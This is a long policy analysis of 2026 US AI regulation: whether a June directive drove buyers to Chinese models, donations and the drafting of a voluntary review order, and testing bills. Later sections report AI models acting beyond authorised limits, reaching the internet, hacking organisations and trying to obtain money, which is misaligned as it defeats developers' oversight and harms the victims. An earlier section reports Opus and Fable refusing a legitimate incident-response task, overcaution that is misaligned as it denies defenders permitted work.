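Buyers who fear losing access can switch to another model, hedge by arranging a backup, or delay their projects. Switching shows up in sales and usage figures, but hedging would barely affect usage because the backup mostly sits idle. Delaying a project doesn't benefit Chinese developers. The senators wrote mainly about hedging and delay, which makes their claim harder to test than one about switching. They supported it with a share price and an anecdote.

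### Zhipu's share price

The senators wrote that an "entity-listed Chinese lab saw its stock price roughly double" after the June directive. Americans need a licence to supply controlled goods or technology to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The senators did not name the lab, but the description fits Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai that trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas.

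Zhipu's shares did more than double. They closed at HK$1,097 on Friday 12 June, hours before Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order reached Anthropic, and at HK$1,457 on Monday, up 32.8 per cent, according to Chang in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. The following week they peaked at HK$2,980, about 2.7 times their price before the order. The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge* also records that peak.

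But on the Saturday afternoon in between, Zhipu announced that it was opening GLM-5.2, its strongest model, to all subscribers of its coding plan, according to Caixin's *智谱盘中一度涨近48% 新模型GLM-5.2已全量开放* (2026). The Hong Kong exchange was closed from the time Anthropic took its models down until after Zhipu's announcement, so Monday's jump can't show how much investors cared about each event.

The starting date also makes the rise look larger, because part of the rise was a recovery from an earlier fall. Zhipu's shares had lost 45 per cent in the two weeks before the directive, falling from a high of HK$1,993, as Caixin's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026) reported on 12 June. Investors were nervous because early shareholders would be free to sell from 8 July.

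Cailian Press' *港股AI双雄遭空头伏击，7月迎超千亿港元解禁潮* (2026) describes several other causes. Zhipu raised its prices for developers by at least 30 per cent while Chinese rivals were cutting theirs. Elon Musk wrote on X that a Chinese model might match Fable 5 in early 2027, and Zhipu's founder replied that it wouldn't take that long. Mainland investors gained access to the shares through a cross-border trading link on 8 June and made net purchases of more than HK$5 billion in two weeks. Few of Zhipu's shares were available to trade, so these purchases moved the price a great deal. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) also credits Beijing's measures to spread the use of AI and its plans to ease stock market listings.

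The directive was still one of the causes. JPMorgan and Bank of America raised their bets on Zhipu because they expected cheap Chinese models to win the business Anthropic had lost, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026). Zhipu used the episode in its marketing, posting that "some frontier models can suddenly become unavailable" and that it believed in a different path.

MiniMax, a rival Chinese developer also listed in Hong Kong, provides a rough comparison. If investors had mainly expected customers to leave American suppliers for Chinese ones, its shares should have gained as well. They rose with Zhipu's for a few days in June. But by 2 July MiniMax had fallen to its lowest price since March, while Zhipu closed at HK$1,754, still 60 per cent above its price before the directive, according to *千亿解禁压顶* (李, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because holders of about a third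 of MiniMax's shares were about to become free to sell, compared with 6 per cent at Zhipu.

Zhipu's gains did not last either. Sina's *港股AI大模型股解禁后为何集体跳水* (2026) reports that the shares fell to around HK$1,000 on 18 August, below their price before the directive, after a newer model disappointed investors. The senators could not have known this on 3 August, but the share price was always weak evidence for their argument. It reflects what investors expect Zhipu to earn, not what customers have done, and a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it in-house pays Zhipu nothing.

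### Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model

The senators' anecdote concerns a real user, Hugging Face. When the company investigated the July break-in, its staff first sent the attack records to models from commercial providers, whose safeguards blocked the requests. The safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Running the model there also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

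The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Washington may well bear some responsibility for Fable's refusals, because Anthropic added a stricter classifier to get the controls lifted. But Opus also refused, and the June directive had never covered it, so Anthropic's own caution must explain at least some of the refusals.

AI models had refused Hugging Face's requests, but no official had cut off its access. A law on when the government may suspend a model would therefore have helped only if it also led developers to block fewer requests. Giving known security teams access to a less restricted model would have helped more directly, as would a strong American open-weight model.

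David Sacks and Hugging Face drew opposite lessons from the episode. Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run in-house. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). His business depends on open models, but he was right about their advantage in this case.

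The episode shows that a capable company will use a Chinese model for a job that American models refuse. But it involved only one job at one company, and that company's business is hosting open models, so it could set one up faster than most.

### What buyers were doing before and after 12 June

Sam Bresnick, the Georgetown researcher, thinks the senators' account leaves out the main reasons for the trend. "Cost and fine-tunability are the drivers of Chinese AI adoption," he told Gioino. Fine-tunability is how easily a company can adapt a model to its own needs. Bresnick gives Trump's "helter-skelter approach" less weight than the senators do, but he agreed that it made matters worse and helped China present itself as the responsible provider of cheap public goods.

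The price difference between Chinese and American models is large. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Gordon reported in June that a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, over fourteen times as much. 许 reported in *DeepSeek 2.0时刻* that GLM-5.2 cost 72 to 82 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Most of the usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models and switch easily between them. Chinese models had been gaining there for months. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, writes that their share began rising in March, from a small fraction of usage to over half. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, put their share at over 45 per cent by late May, up from less than 2 per cent a year before. In the week of the directive, the four most-used models were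 all from Chinese companies, and most of that week had passed before Lutnick acted.

By early July Chinese models had 46.4 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and American models 35.7 per cent, according to Forkast. Compared with Digital Applied's figure, this suggests that the Chinese share hardly changed in the weeks around the directive, though the two outlets may have counted differently. Forkast argues that businesses are routing around Washington's restrictions, but a figure from July alone can't show that. Among American companies the Chinese share was higher, at 63 per cent in the first week of July, up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier, according to an estimate in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. The estimate doesn't show how much of that rise came in the three weeks after the directive.

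Several American companies also decided to move away from flat-rate subscriptions over the same period, and Digital Today links this change to the gap between American and Chinese usage. Customers who start paying for each token have a new reason to look for cheaper ones.

OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Developers who use it like to shop around, and the site doesn't record contracts that large companies sign directly with Anthropic or OpenAI, or models that companies run in-house. Counting tokens rather than spending gives cheap models a larger share. Anthropic had only about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). Customers were evidently still paying for American models where they thought the work justified the price.

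Several named companies follow that pattern. DoorDash, the food delivery company, gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI. Its leaders plan to keep the most sensitive tasks with an American provider. DoorDash's research lab reported that Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5 both performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before (Tolomia, 2026, *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain its use*). The company was apparently still interested in Fable 5, one of the two models the government had suspended.

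*Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Airbnb and Siemens are experimenting with Chinese models and that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 agent using a Kimi model from Moonshot. The startup Lindy reportedly replaced Anthropic's tools with DeepSeek's, which Sataua presents as part of the same search for lower costs. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned Sataua against seeing a wholesale migration. He expects companies to use an open model for one task and Claude for another.

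Some of this adoption came before the directive. In April, the Republican chairs of two House committees had already begun asking Airbnb and Cursor's parent company about their use of Chinese models. Their July letter to DoorDash listed the models' attractions as capability, lower costs, customisation and "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". The last is a hedge against dependence on a few suppliers, which can raise prices or withdraw a product even without government action.

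Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days when the government stopped it, so few customers could have built much on it. The directive was more of a warning about what might happen to other models than a large loss in itself, and a warning would take time to affect companies' choices.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

A cheaper model is of little use to a company if it can't do the work. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier when it released V4. GLM-5.2 came closer on some tasks. Zhipu reported that it scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming jobs, against 75.1 for Opus 4.8. On SWE-Marathon, a harder test, it scored 13 against Opus's 26. A customer might never notice the difference in routine programming, but would probably notice it on the hardest jobs.

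Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, still trailed the best closed models on public sale by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the subject of the June directive, the research group Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

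These lags partly support the senators' argument that companies hedging against lost access will turn to Chinese models. A company that wants a model nobody can take away gets a better one from China than from the United States. But the organisations using Mythos 5 for cyber defence, whose loss of access was most serious, had no Chinese substitute of similar strength.

### Weighing the price against an outage

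A simple calculation shows when the fear of losing access could change a company's decision. Suppose a company needs 100 million output tokens a month. At the June prices, excluding input charges, Fable 5 costs it $60,000 a year and DeepSeek V4 Pro $4,176, a difference of $55,824. If the company sees a 25 per cent chance each year of an eighteen-day suspension, as long as the one in June, and would lose $1,000 a day, the expected cost is 0.25 × 18 × $1,000, or $4,500 a year. The probabilities and daily losses are assumptions, chosen to compare a company that could manage without the model with one that depends on it.

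| Yearly cost of relying on Fable 5 | A lost day costs $1,000 | A lost day costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra price over DeepSeek V4 Pro | $55,824 | $55,824 |
| Expected outage cost, 25 per cent risk | $4,500 | $90,000 |
| Expected outage cost, 5 per cent risk | $900 | $18,000 |
| Expected outage cost, 25 per cent risk, with a backup ready in one day | $250 | $5,000 |

For the company that loses $1,000 a day, price matters about twelve times as much as the outage. Clearer rules that cut the risk to 5 per cent would save it $3,600 a year, which would rarely change its decision.

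Suppose that Fable 5's better work is worth $100,000 a year to the company that loses $20,000 a day. At a 25 per cent risk, Fable 5 costs the company $145,824 more than DeepSeek, counting price and expected outages. That is more than the better work is worth, so the company should switch. At a 5 per cent risk, the difference falls to $73,824 and it should stay. This is the strongest case for the senators' argument, because clear rules that lowered the risk this far would win the company back.

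But the company could spend less by keeping Fable 5 and preparing a backup. Its expected outage cost would then drop to $5,000, though it would also have to pay for testing the backup. The backup needn't be Chinese. The June directive covered two models, so a customer could have fallen back on an older Claude model or one of OpenAI's. A Chinese open-weight model is the better backup only if the company fears that Washington might restrict several American developers at once, or if it is foreign and fears being cut off because of its nationality. The limited release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the directive, made the first fear more reasonable.

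### Senator Cotton's different remedies

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July, five days before the Democrats did. He too was worried about "American companies increasingly relying on Chinese AI models", according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026). But he praised the administration's efforts and attributed the trend to China's "aggressive AI diffusion strategy" and gaps in what America offers.

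Cotton cited an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American startups build applications on Chinese models. That figure is a poor measure of how much startups depend on those models, since a firm that uses one for a minor feature presumably counts the same as a firm that uses nothing else. His specific worry, which was easier to check, was that defence contractors write software for the Department of War with Cursor, whose coding agent uses a Kimi model.

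He proposed keeping strict export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, extending existing bans on DeepSeek to other Chinese models, and barring contractors across the government from using such models. He also asked the administration to support American open models, to give customers a cheaper choice for work where price matters more than ability.

Cotton's last proposal fits the evidence on prices better than anything in the August letter. Bresnick similarly said that the United States has to compete on openness and cost. A contractor ban would reduce the use of Chinese models in sensitive work, whatever the reason contractors use them, but contractors would pay more until a good American alternative existed. Under either measure, customers would still not know when the government might suspend a closed American model. The Democrats wanted to solve that problem, so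 Congress could adopt both sets of remedies without contradiction.

### The risks of relying on Chinese models

A company that sends its data to a Chinese developer's servers exposes it to the developer and potentially to Beijing. Running the model in-house removes that risk, but Cotton warned that developers could hide backdoors in the weights and that audits give only "limited assurances" against them. Bresnick worries most about startups short of cash, which may feed sensitive data into foreign models with less scrutiny than a large company would apply.

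American policy is a risk for these users too. No law stops most private companies from using Chinese models, but the House committees are investigating, and the White House science office said in July that Moonshot may have run a covert operation to copy American models' abilities. A defence supplier that adopts Kimi to protect itself from another directive like June's could lose access to it under Cotton's ban. Unclear American rules therefore make Chinese models a less reliable alternative than the senators suggested, at least for companies in the United States.

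Beijing can also restrict access. Bresnick told Gioino in August that there was already "scuttlebutt" about denying foreigners China's most advanced models. He said a company that had built its software around Chinese AI could suddenly stop getting updates.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that developers have already open-sourced or published in papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed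 technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft changes nothing for a company that has already downloaded a model. Access to the next version is less certain, because officials could still refuse permission under simplified licensing. The company could keep using the open-weight model it has, but closed models improve every few months, so without updates that model would soon be a poor backup.

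Unlike the June directive, China's draft would not restrict foreigners' use of models over the internet. Beijing also published the draft before making it final, so foreign customers had some warning.

### How much of the shift can regulation explain?

Most of the rise in Chinese models' use up to the summer of 2026 came before the June directive, so the directive can explain little of it. Price and open weights explain it better, because they fit the timing and are the reasons that companies and even critical lawmakers give. Unpredictable policy probably led some customers to hedge after June, mostly foreign buyers and companies that an outage would hurt badly. The senators were right about the incentive, but neither of their examples shows a customer who left an American model for fear of losing access.

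OpenRouter and the big cloud companies host both Chinese and American models, so they could do much to settle how large the effect is. They would need to track what customers who were using Anthropic's models in early June used during the eighteen days, and whether they returned to Anthropic afterward. A lasting move to GLM-5.2 would support the senators' claim, but a move to GPT-5.5 would be evidence against it.

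Comparing foreign and American customers would also help, since the directive gave foreigners more to fear. If Chinese models gained at the same rate in both groups, the likelier causes would be price and the new models Zhipu and Moonshot released in June and July. Showing that companies hedged would take other evidence, such as contracts that require a backup model or surveys asking companies whether they prepared one after June, which model they chose and why.

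## Was Trump "too busy cashing in", as the Progressive Caucus chair said?

While the five senators criticised how the administration made its decisions, Greg Casar accused Trump of putting money first. "He took millions from AI billionaires," Casar wrote in a social media post on 3 August, which the progressive news site Common Dreams reproduced. He complained that after "extremely dangerous AI cybersecurity problems", Trump was offering a voluntary review "that no one has seen". He called the president "too busy cashing in to protect our jobs or national security".

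Anyone can check whether Trump took the money and whether the review was voluntary and unseen. Casar also implied that the money explains the policy, which is much harder to prove.

He was right that the review was voluntary, but "no one has seen" is an exaggeration. Several industry sources told CNN that they had not seen draft details by the Friday before the announcement, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. According to a Politico report summarised in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), they jointly asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares versions of a model, and the White House agreed.

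Three of the companies under review had helped to shape the framework, which arguably supports Casar's argument more strongly than if nobody had read it. A coalition of advocacy groups raised the same worry in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

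Common Dreams pairs Casar's post with a remark by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that "the upcoming executive order on AI is COMPLETELY VOLUNTARY". Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 two months earlier, so Lieu probably wrote this in May, when reporters were describing drafts of it. He could conceivably have meant a different draft order, for a self-regulatory body for AI companies, described in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Either way, he was not reacting to the framework announced in August.

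### Who gave what

Federal law bars companies from giving to a presidential candidate's campaign, and in 2024 it capped a person's gifts at $3,300 per election. The large sums went to other bodies. Some went to super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate their spending with the candidate. The main gifts from people and companies in AI, according to filings with the Federal Election Commission, were these:

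| Giver | Amount | Recipient | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of the AI developer xAI | More than $250 million | Groups backing Trump's campaign, chiefly Musk's America PAC | 2024 |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna | $25 million | MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump | September 2025 |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | $1 million | Trump's inauguration | Winter 2024–25 |
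| Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia | $1 million each | Trump's inauguration | Winter 2024–25 |

"Millions" was therefore an understatement, although Trump personally received little of this money. Technology companies also gave to Joe Biden's inauguration, but they gave less. Microsoft gave $500,000, Google $337,500 and Amazon $276,509, while Meta and OpenAI gave nothing, according to techyes' *Elizabeth warren senator press big tech trump donations*, an unofficial repost of a news article.

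Companies have also paid Trump to settle lawsuits. Meta reportedly agreed in January 2025 to pay him $25 million, including $22 million for his presidential library. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter asking Meta what had happened to the $22 million, since the organisation set up to manage the library fund had dissolved. Rice (2026), Meta's vice-president for public policy, replied that the company had paid "strictly for the purpose of settling the pending claims". In September 2025, Google agreed to settle Trump's suit against YouTube by putting $22 million toward his White House ballroom.

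A generous settlement of a weak claim can work like a gift, even though a settlement isn't one. Meta's other terms are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell what the company thought it was getting for its money.

Companies also gave to the ballroom voluntarily. In October 2025 the White House named Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir among the donors, but did not say how much each had given. These companies want many things from the government besides lenient AI rules. In letters about the donations, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office notes that Amazon faces a federal competition case that should go to trial in early 2027. Amazon may have donated with that case or AI policy in mind, or for other reasons.

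"Cashing in" suggests personal profit, and none of these gifts was income for Trump. His family's investments come closer to that description. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, a firm that has invested in Musk's SpaceX and xAI. But a stake in one developer gives the family a reason to favour that developer over its rivals, not necessarily to leave the whole industry alone. Casar does not mention the stake in his post.

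### How the review became voluntary and shorter

Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut made the most specific case for industry influence in a letter to Bessent, Lutnick and other officials in early October, two months after Casar's post. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the letter. Warren had been pressing the point since June, when she urged the chair of the Senate Banking Committee to question Bessent and Lutnick about the administration's failure to "meaningfully oversee the industry" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

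*共和党斥AI危险论* (李丹, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Wallstreetcn, sets out the senators' account. They wrote that in May the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a plan for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited set of users. The government could have blocked models that posed unacceptable risks. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the administration made the system voluntary and narrowed its scope. It later cut a 90-day testing window to 30 days, after Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly took their concerns to Trump.

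The senators relied on press reports for this history. Accounts from early May partly support the claim about a mandatory draft. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, said the White House was considering an order that could include a formal government review of all new models. Officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not be able to block them.

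Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) gave a different account of the cyber office's own plan, reporting that the office was discussing a requirement for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. That would have been mandatory, but much narrower than a check on every frontier model. Neither article mentions a 60-day evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that a White House official called talk of an order "speculation".

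The system was already voluntary by 20 May, when Axios reported on a draft under which developers would share models at least 90 days before release through a "voluntary framework". The draft soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* quotes its clause ruling out mandatory licensing, which is identical to the one in the order Trump later signed. Some accounts obscure this, such as The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, which calls the original 90 days "mandated". Musk and Zuckerberg's late appeals did not turn a compulsory 90-day review into a voluntary one, whatever else they achieved.

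The White House had invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks called Trump that morning without telling other officials, one of whom said Sacks "derailed it". Sacks reportedly raised industry fears that a voluntary review would harden into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

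Trump may instead have called off the ceremony because some chief executives could not attend, according to reports cited by Gizmodo. Tech Jack Solutions, a small technology site, notes that the White House has not confirmed the reported lobbying calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks.

According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within two weeks, despite initial resistance from Sacks. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models were only becoming more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Trump approved the new text on 1 June, once he felt there was enough industry support for a 30-day window. Aides had changed little else of substance.

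Industry leaders had reportedly wanted 14 days, so they did not get everything they wanted. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured both the shorter window and the voluntary design while others pushed for mandatory review. If so, he had secured the voluntary design before the cancelled ceremony, because the leaked draft already contained it.

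The White House presented its closeness to industry as a virtue. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston told WIRED that the order reflected Trump's "commonsense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". According to FedScoop (2026), Bessent told Senator Warner at a hearing on 3 June that the order struck "a very good balance" and disputed that the administration had scaled it back. The review period had shrunk by two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with his denial.

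### Did money buy the result?

The drafting history is good evidence that executives had access to the people writing the order, and that the order changed in their favor after they used that access. It is weaker evidence that donations bought the access. Any White House planning to review frontier models would talk to the few companies that build them, and a president would probably take a call from the head of Meta whether or not Meta had donated to his inauguration.

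Casar could point to the Trump allies who lost the argument. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to require testing, Frazier and Rozenshtein note. They had been loyal to Trump for years, but the order was much closer to what executives with far more money wanted. Sacks is hard to place in this comparison because he had co-hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in June 2024 but had also run the administration's AI policy and argued against regulation throughout.

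However, money doesn't explain how the administration has treated individual companies. Officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June despite Brockman's $25 million. According to the senators' own letter, Anthropic was among the companies that objected to the mandatory draft, yet it was on poor terms with the White House and lost two products to the June directive days after the signing.

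Overall, policy also became stricter after most of the gifts. Trump cancelled Biden's testing rules on his first day in office, then set up his own review sixteen months later. By late June, executives who had backed his deregulation agenda were complaining that his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that in September technology executives were asking for regulation while Trump and Congress held back. If donors had paid to be left alone, they failed, but they might still have got a weaker review than they would have faced otherwise, which is the comparison that matters for Casar's charge.

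There are other explanations for a weak review. Trump cited competition with China, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* also attributes the May cancellation to that concern. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* credits the continuing influence of accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Officials who sincerely hold these views would have written much the same order without any donations.

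The order may also compel nobody because Trump lacked the legal power to do so. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck called a voluntary review the "legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". Lutnick nevertheless found a way to compel Anthropic ten days after the order. The legal limit doesn't explain why Trump did not ask Congress for the power.

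Someone with no stake in the industry could also prefer a 30-day review to a 90-day one. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* argues that 90 days would discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme because it is longer than a product cycle. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute counted six model releases in one recent three-month period, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI had the staff to review that many at once. These arguments concern the length of the review and don't justify letting companies skip it.

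Warren and Blumenthal asked for records that could narrow this down. They wanted, by 19 October, details of meetings and messages with companies about the order, each version of the draft, and the companies' answers to a 31-question survey that the cyber office had reportedly sent out. They also asked whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups, academics or critical infrastructure operators. With dated drafts, an investigator could match each change to the calls and meetings just before it, but even a close match would show only that lobbying worked. Casar's claim about the gifts is sound, but his explanation of the policy remains a suspicion because nobody has published evidence that an official or a donor linked the policy to donations.

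### AI money in Democratic campaigns

Democrats receive AI money too. Leading the Future, a pro-AI industry super PAC whose main donors include Brockman, entered 2026 with $70 million in cash. AI Money Watch, a project of the progressive group Demand Progress, found that four of the five candidates Leading the Future had spent most on were Democrats. The super PAC spent over $1 million each on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois, Ben McAdams in Utah and Ritchie Torres in New York, according to Common Dreams.

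Casar attacked this spending the same week he attacked Trump's. He urged Democrats to refuse the money, "even if it means we don't win over all the money", and predicted that the industry's donors would become as toxic to Democratic voters as the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. His stance protects him, but not his party, from a charge of hypocrisy.

Some political money from AI companies goes to supporters of regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. A donation from an AI company is therefore weak evidence by itself of which policy the donor wants.

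### What progressives wanted instead

On 7 August Casar, with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Large AI companies would pay a tax on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The money would fund a new agency that creates jobs in areas like housing, infrastructure and child care, and the tax rate would rise if unemployment rose.

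Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who supports the bill, said the tax would raise little if Silicon Valley was wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. That would be true only if AI companies also sold little, because the tax falls on sales whether or not anyone loses a job.

Three days later Casar turned to the July break-ins. He and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led a letter demanding OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face incident, which 28 members signed besides Casar. *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) lists more of their questions, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the open internet without permission, whether anyone had warned the company, when it could have stopped the incident, and whether any model had tried to undermine the company's control over future models.

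A similar letter to Anthropic concerned three incidents in which its models had hacked other organisations. The members asked why the company's evaluation partner had missed the incidents, and asked about Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had "tried and failed" to get real money, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). Casar's letters raised issues that the five senators' nine questions did not.

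OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, but on 2 September Casar called their answers insufficient because neither had released its logs. OpenAI's reply did reveal security errors, including poor sandboxing (sealing off a system under test from other computers). Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) gives 15 September as his new deadline. As a member of the minority, Casar had no power to enforce his deadlines.

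On 10 August, Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez of Illinois led a letter asking Republican Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They also wanted Americans to hear from independent experts, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, so a hearing would have put some pressure on the executives to answer truthfully, but only the Republican majority could call one.

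Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Senate Democrats, went much further that day. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) asked their companies to pause AI development, arguing that the conditions under which they had promised to do so had been met ("That moment is here"). Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would halt development if a model crossed a critical threshold without adequate safeguards.

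As evidence, Sanders cited the July break-ins, the first use of AI to create new viruses, and the CIA director's comparison of AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". He did not cite results from the companies' tests for whether a model has crossed their thresholds, so an executive could reply that the promises did not yet apply. He also did not say how long a pause should last or what would end it. He warned that he and his colleagues would act if the companies did not, and in September he and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

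These progressives saw the companies' power as the danger, while the five senators worried more about the companies' customers. The senators objected that Trump's approach "undermines U.S. competitiveness", according to the text published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff. They addressed all their questions to officials, whereas Casar and Sanders wrote to chief executives and wanted them to hand over records, testify, pay more tax or stop work.

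The two approaches could conflict. Under Casar's bill, an American company selling access to a closed model would owe tax on every sale. A company deploying an open-weight model would owe tax only if it used the model to cut workforce costs, so a business that downloaded a Chinese model for some other purpose would owe nothing. Companies already chose Chinese models mainly for their price, and the bill would widen the price gap that the senators wanted to close, by an amount that depends on the tax rate.

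## What would testing required by law have looked like?

The five senators asked for a "statutory framework" in the August letter but named no bill. Two weeks earlier, one of them, Mark Warner, had introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which would require developers to give the NSA their most capable models before release. Other proposals included a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, two House bills from the same week as Warner's, and a House draft from June. None of these five proposals combines a government test before release with a power to block the release.

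### Warner's plan for testing at the NSA

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July in a package that also dealt with data centres and worker retraining, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that he had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July too, and Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) quoted Warner calling it "precisely why we need secure testing with government agencies engaged". But his bill would not necessarily have brought the NSA in before the break-in, because developers would have to start sharing a model only 21 days before putting it on the market, and OpenAI was still testing internally.

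Under Warner's bill, the developer would hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The weights matter because the bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. With the weights, testers could modify the model to check what others might be able to make it do. The bill's definition is broader than the one in Executive Order 14409, which is limited to skill at cyber operations.

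An AI Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, would design the tests used to decide which models qualify. Its members would be officials and outside experts, some from AI companies. They would need security clearances and could not vote on matters that would directly benefit their employers. The board would give independent experts a role in designing tests, which the senators asked about in August.

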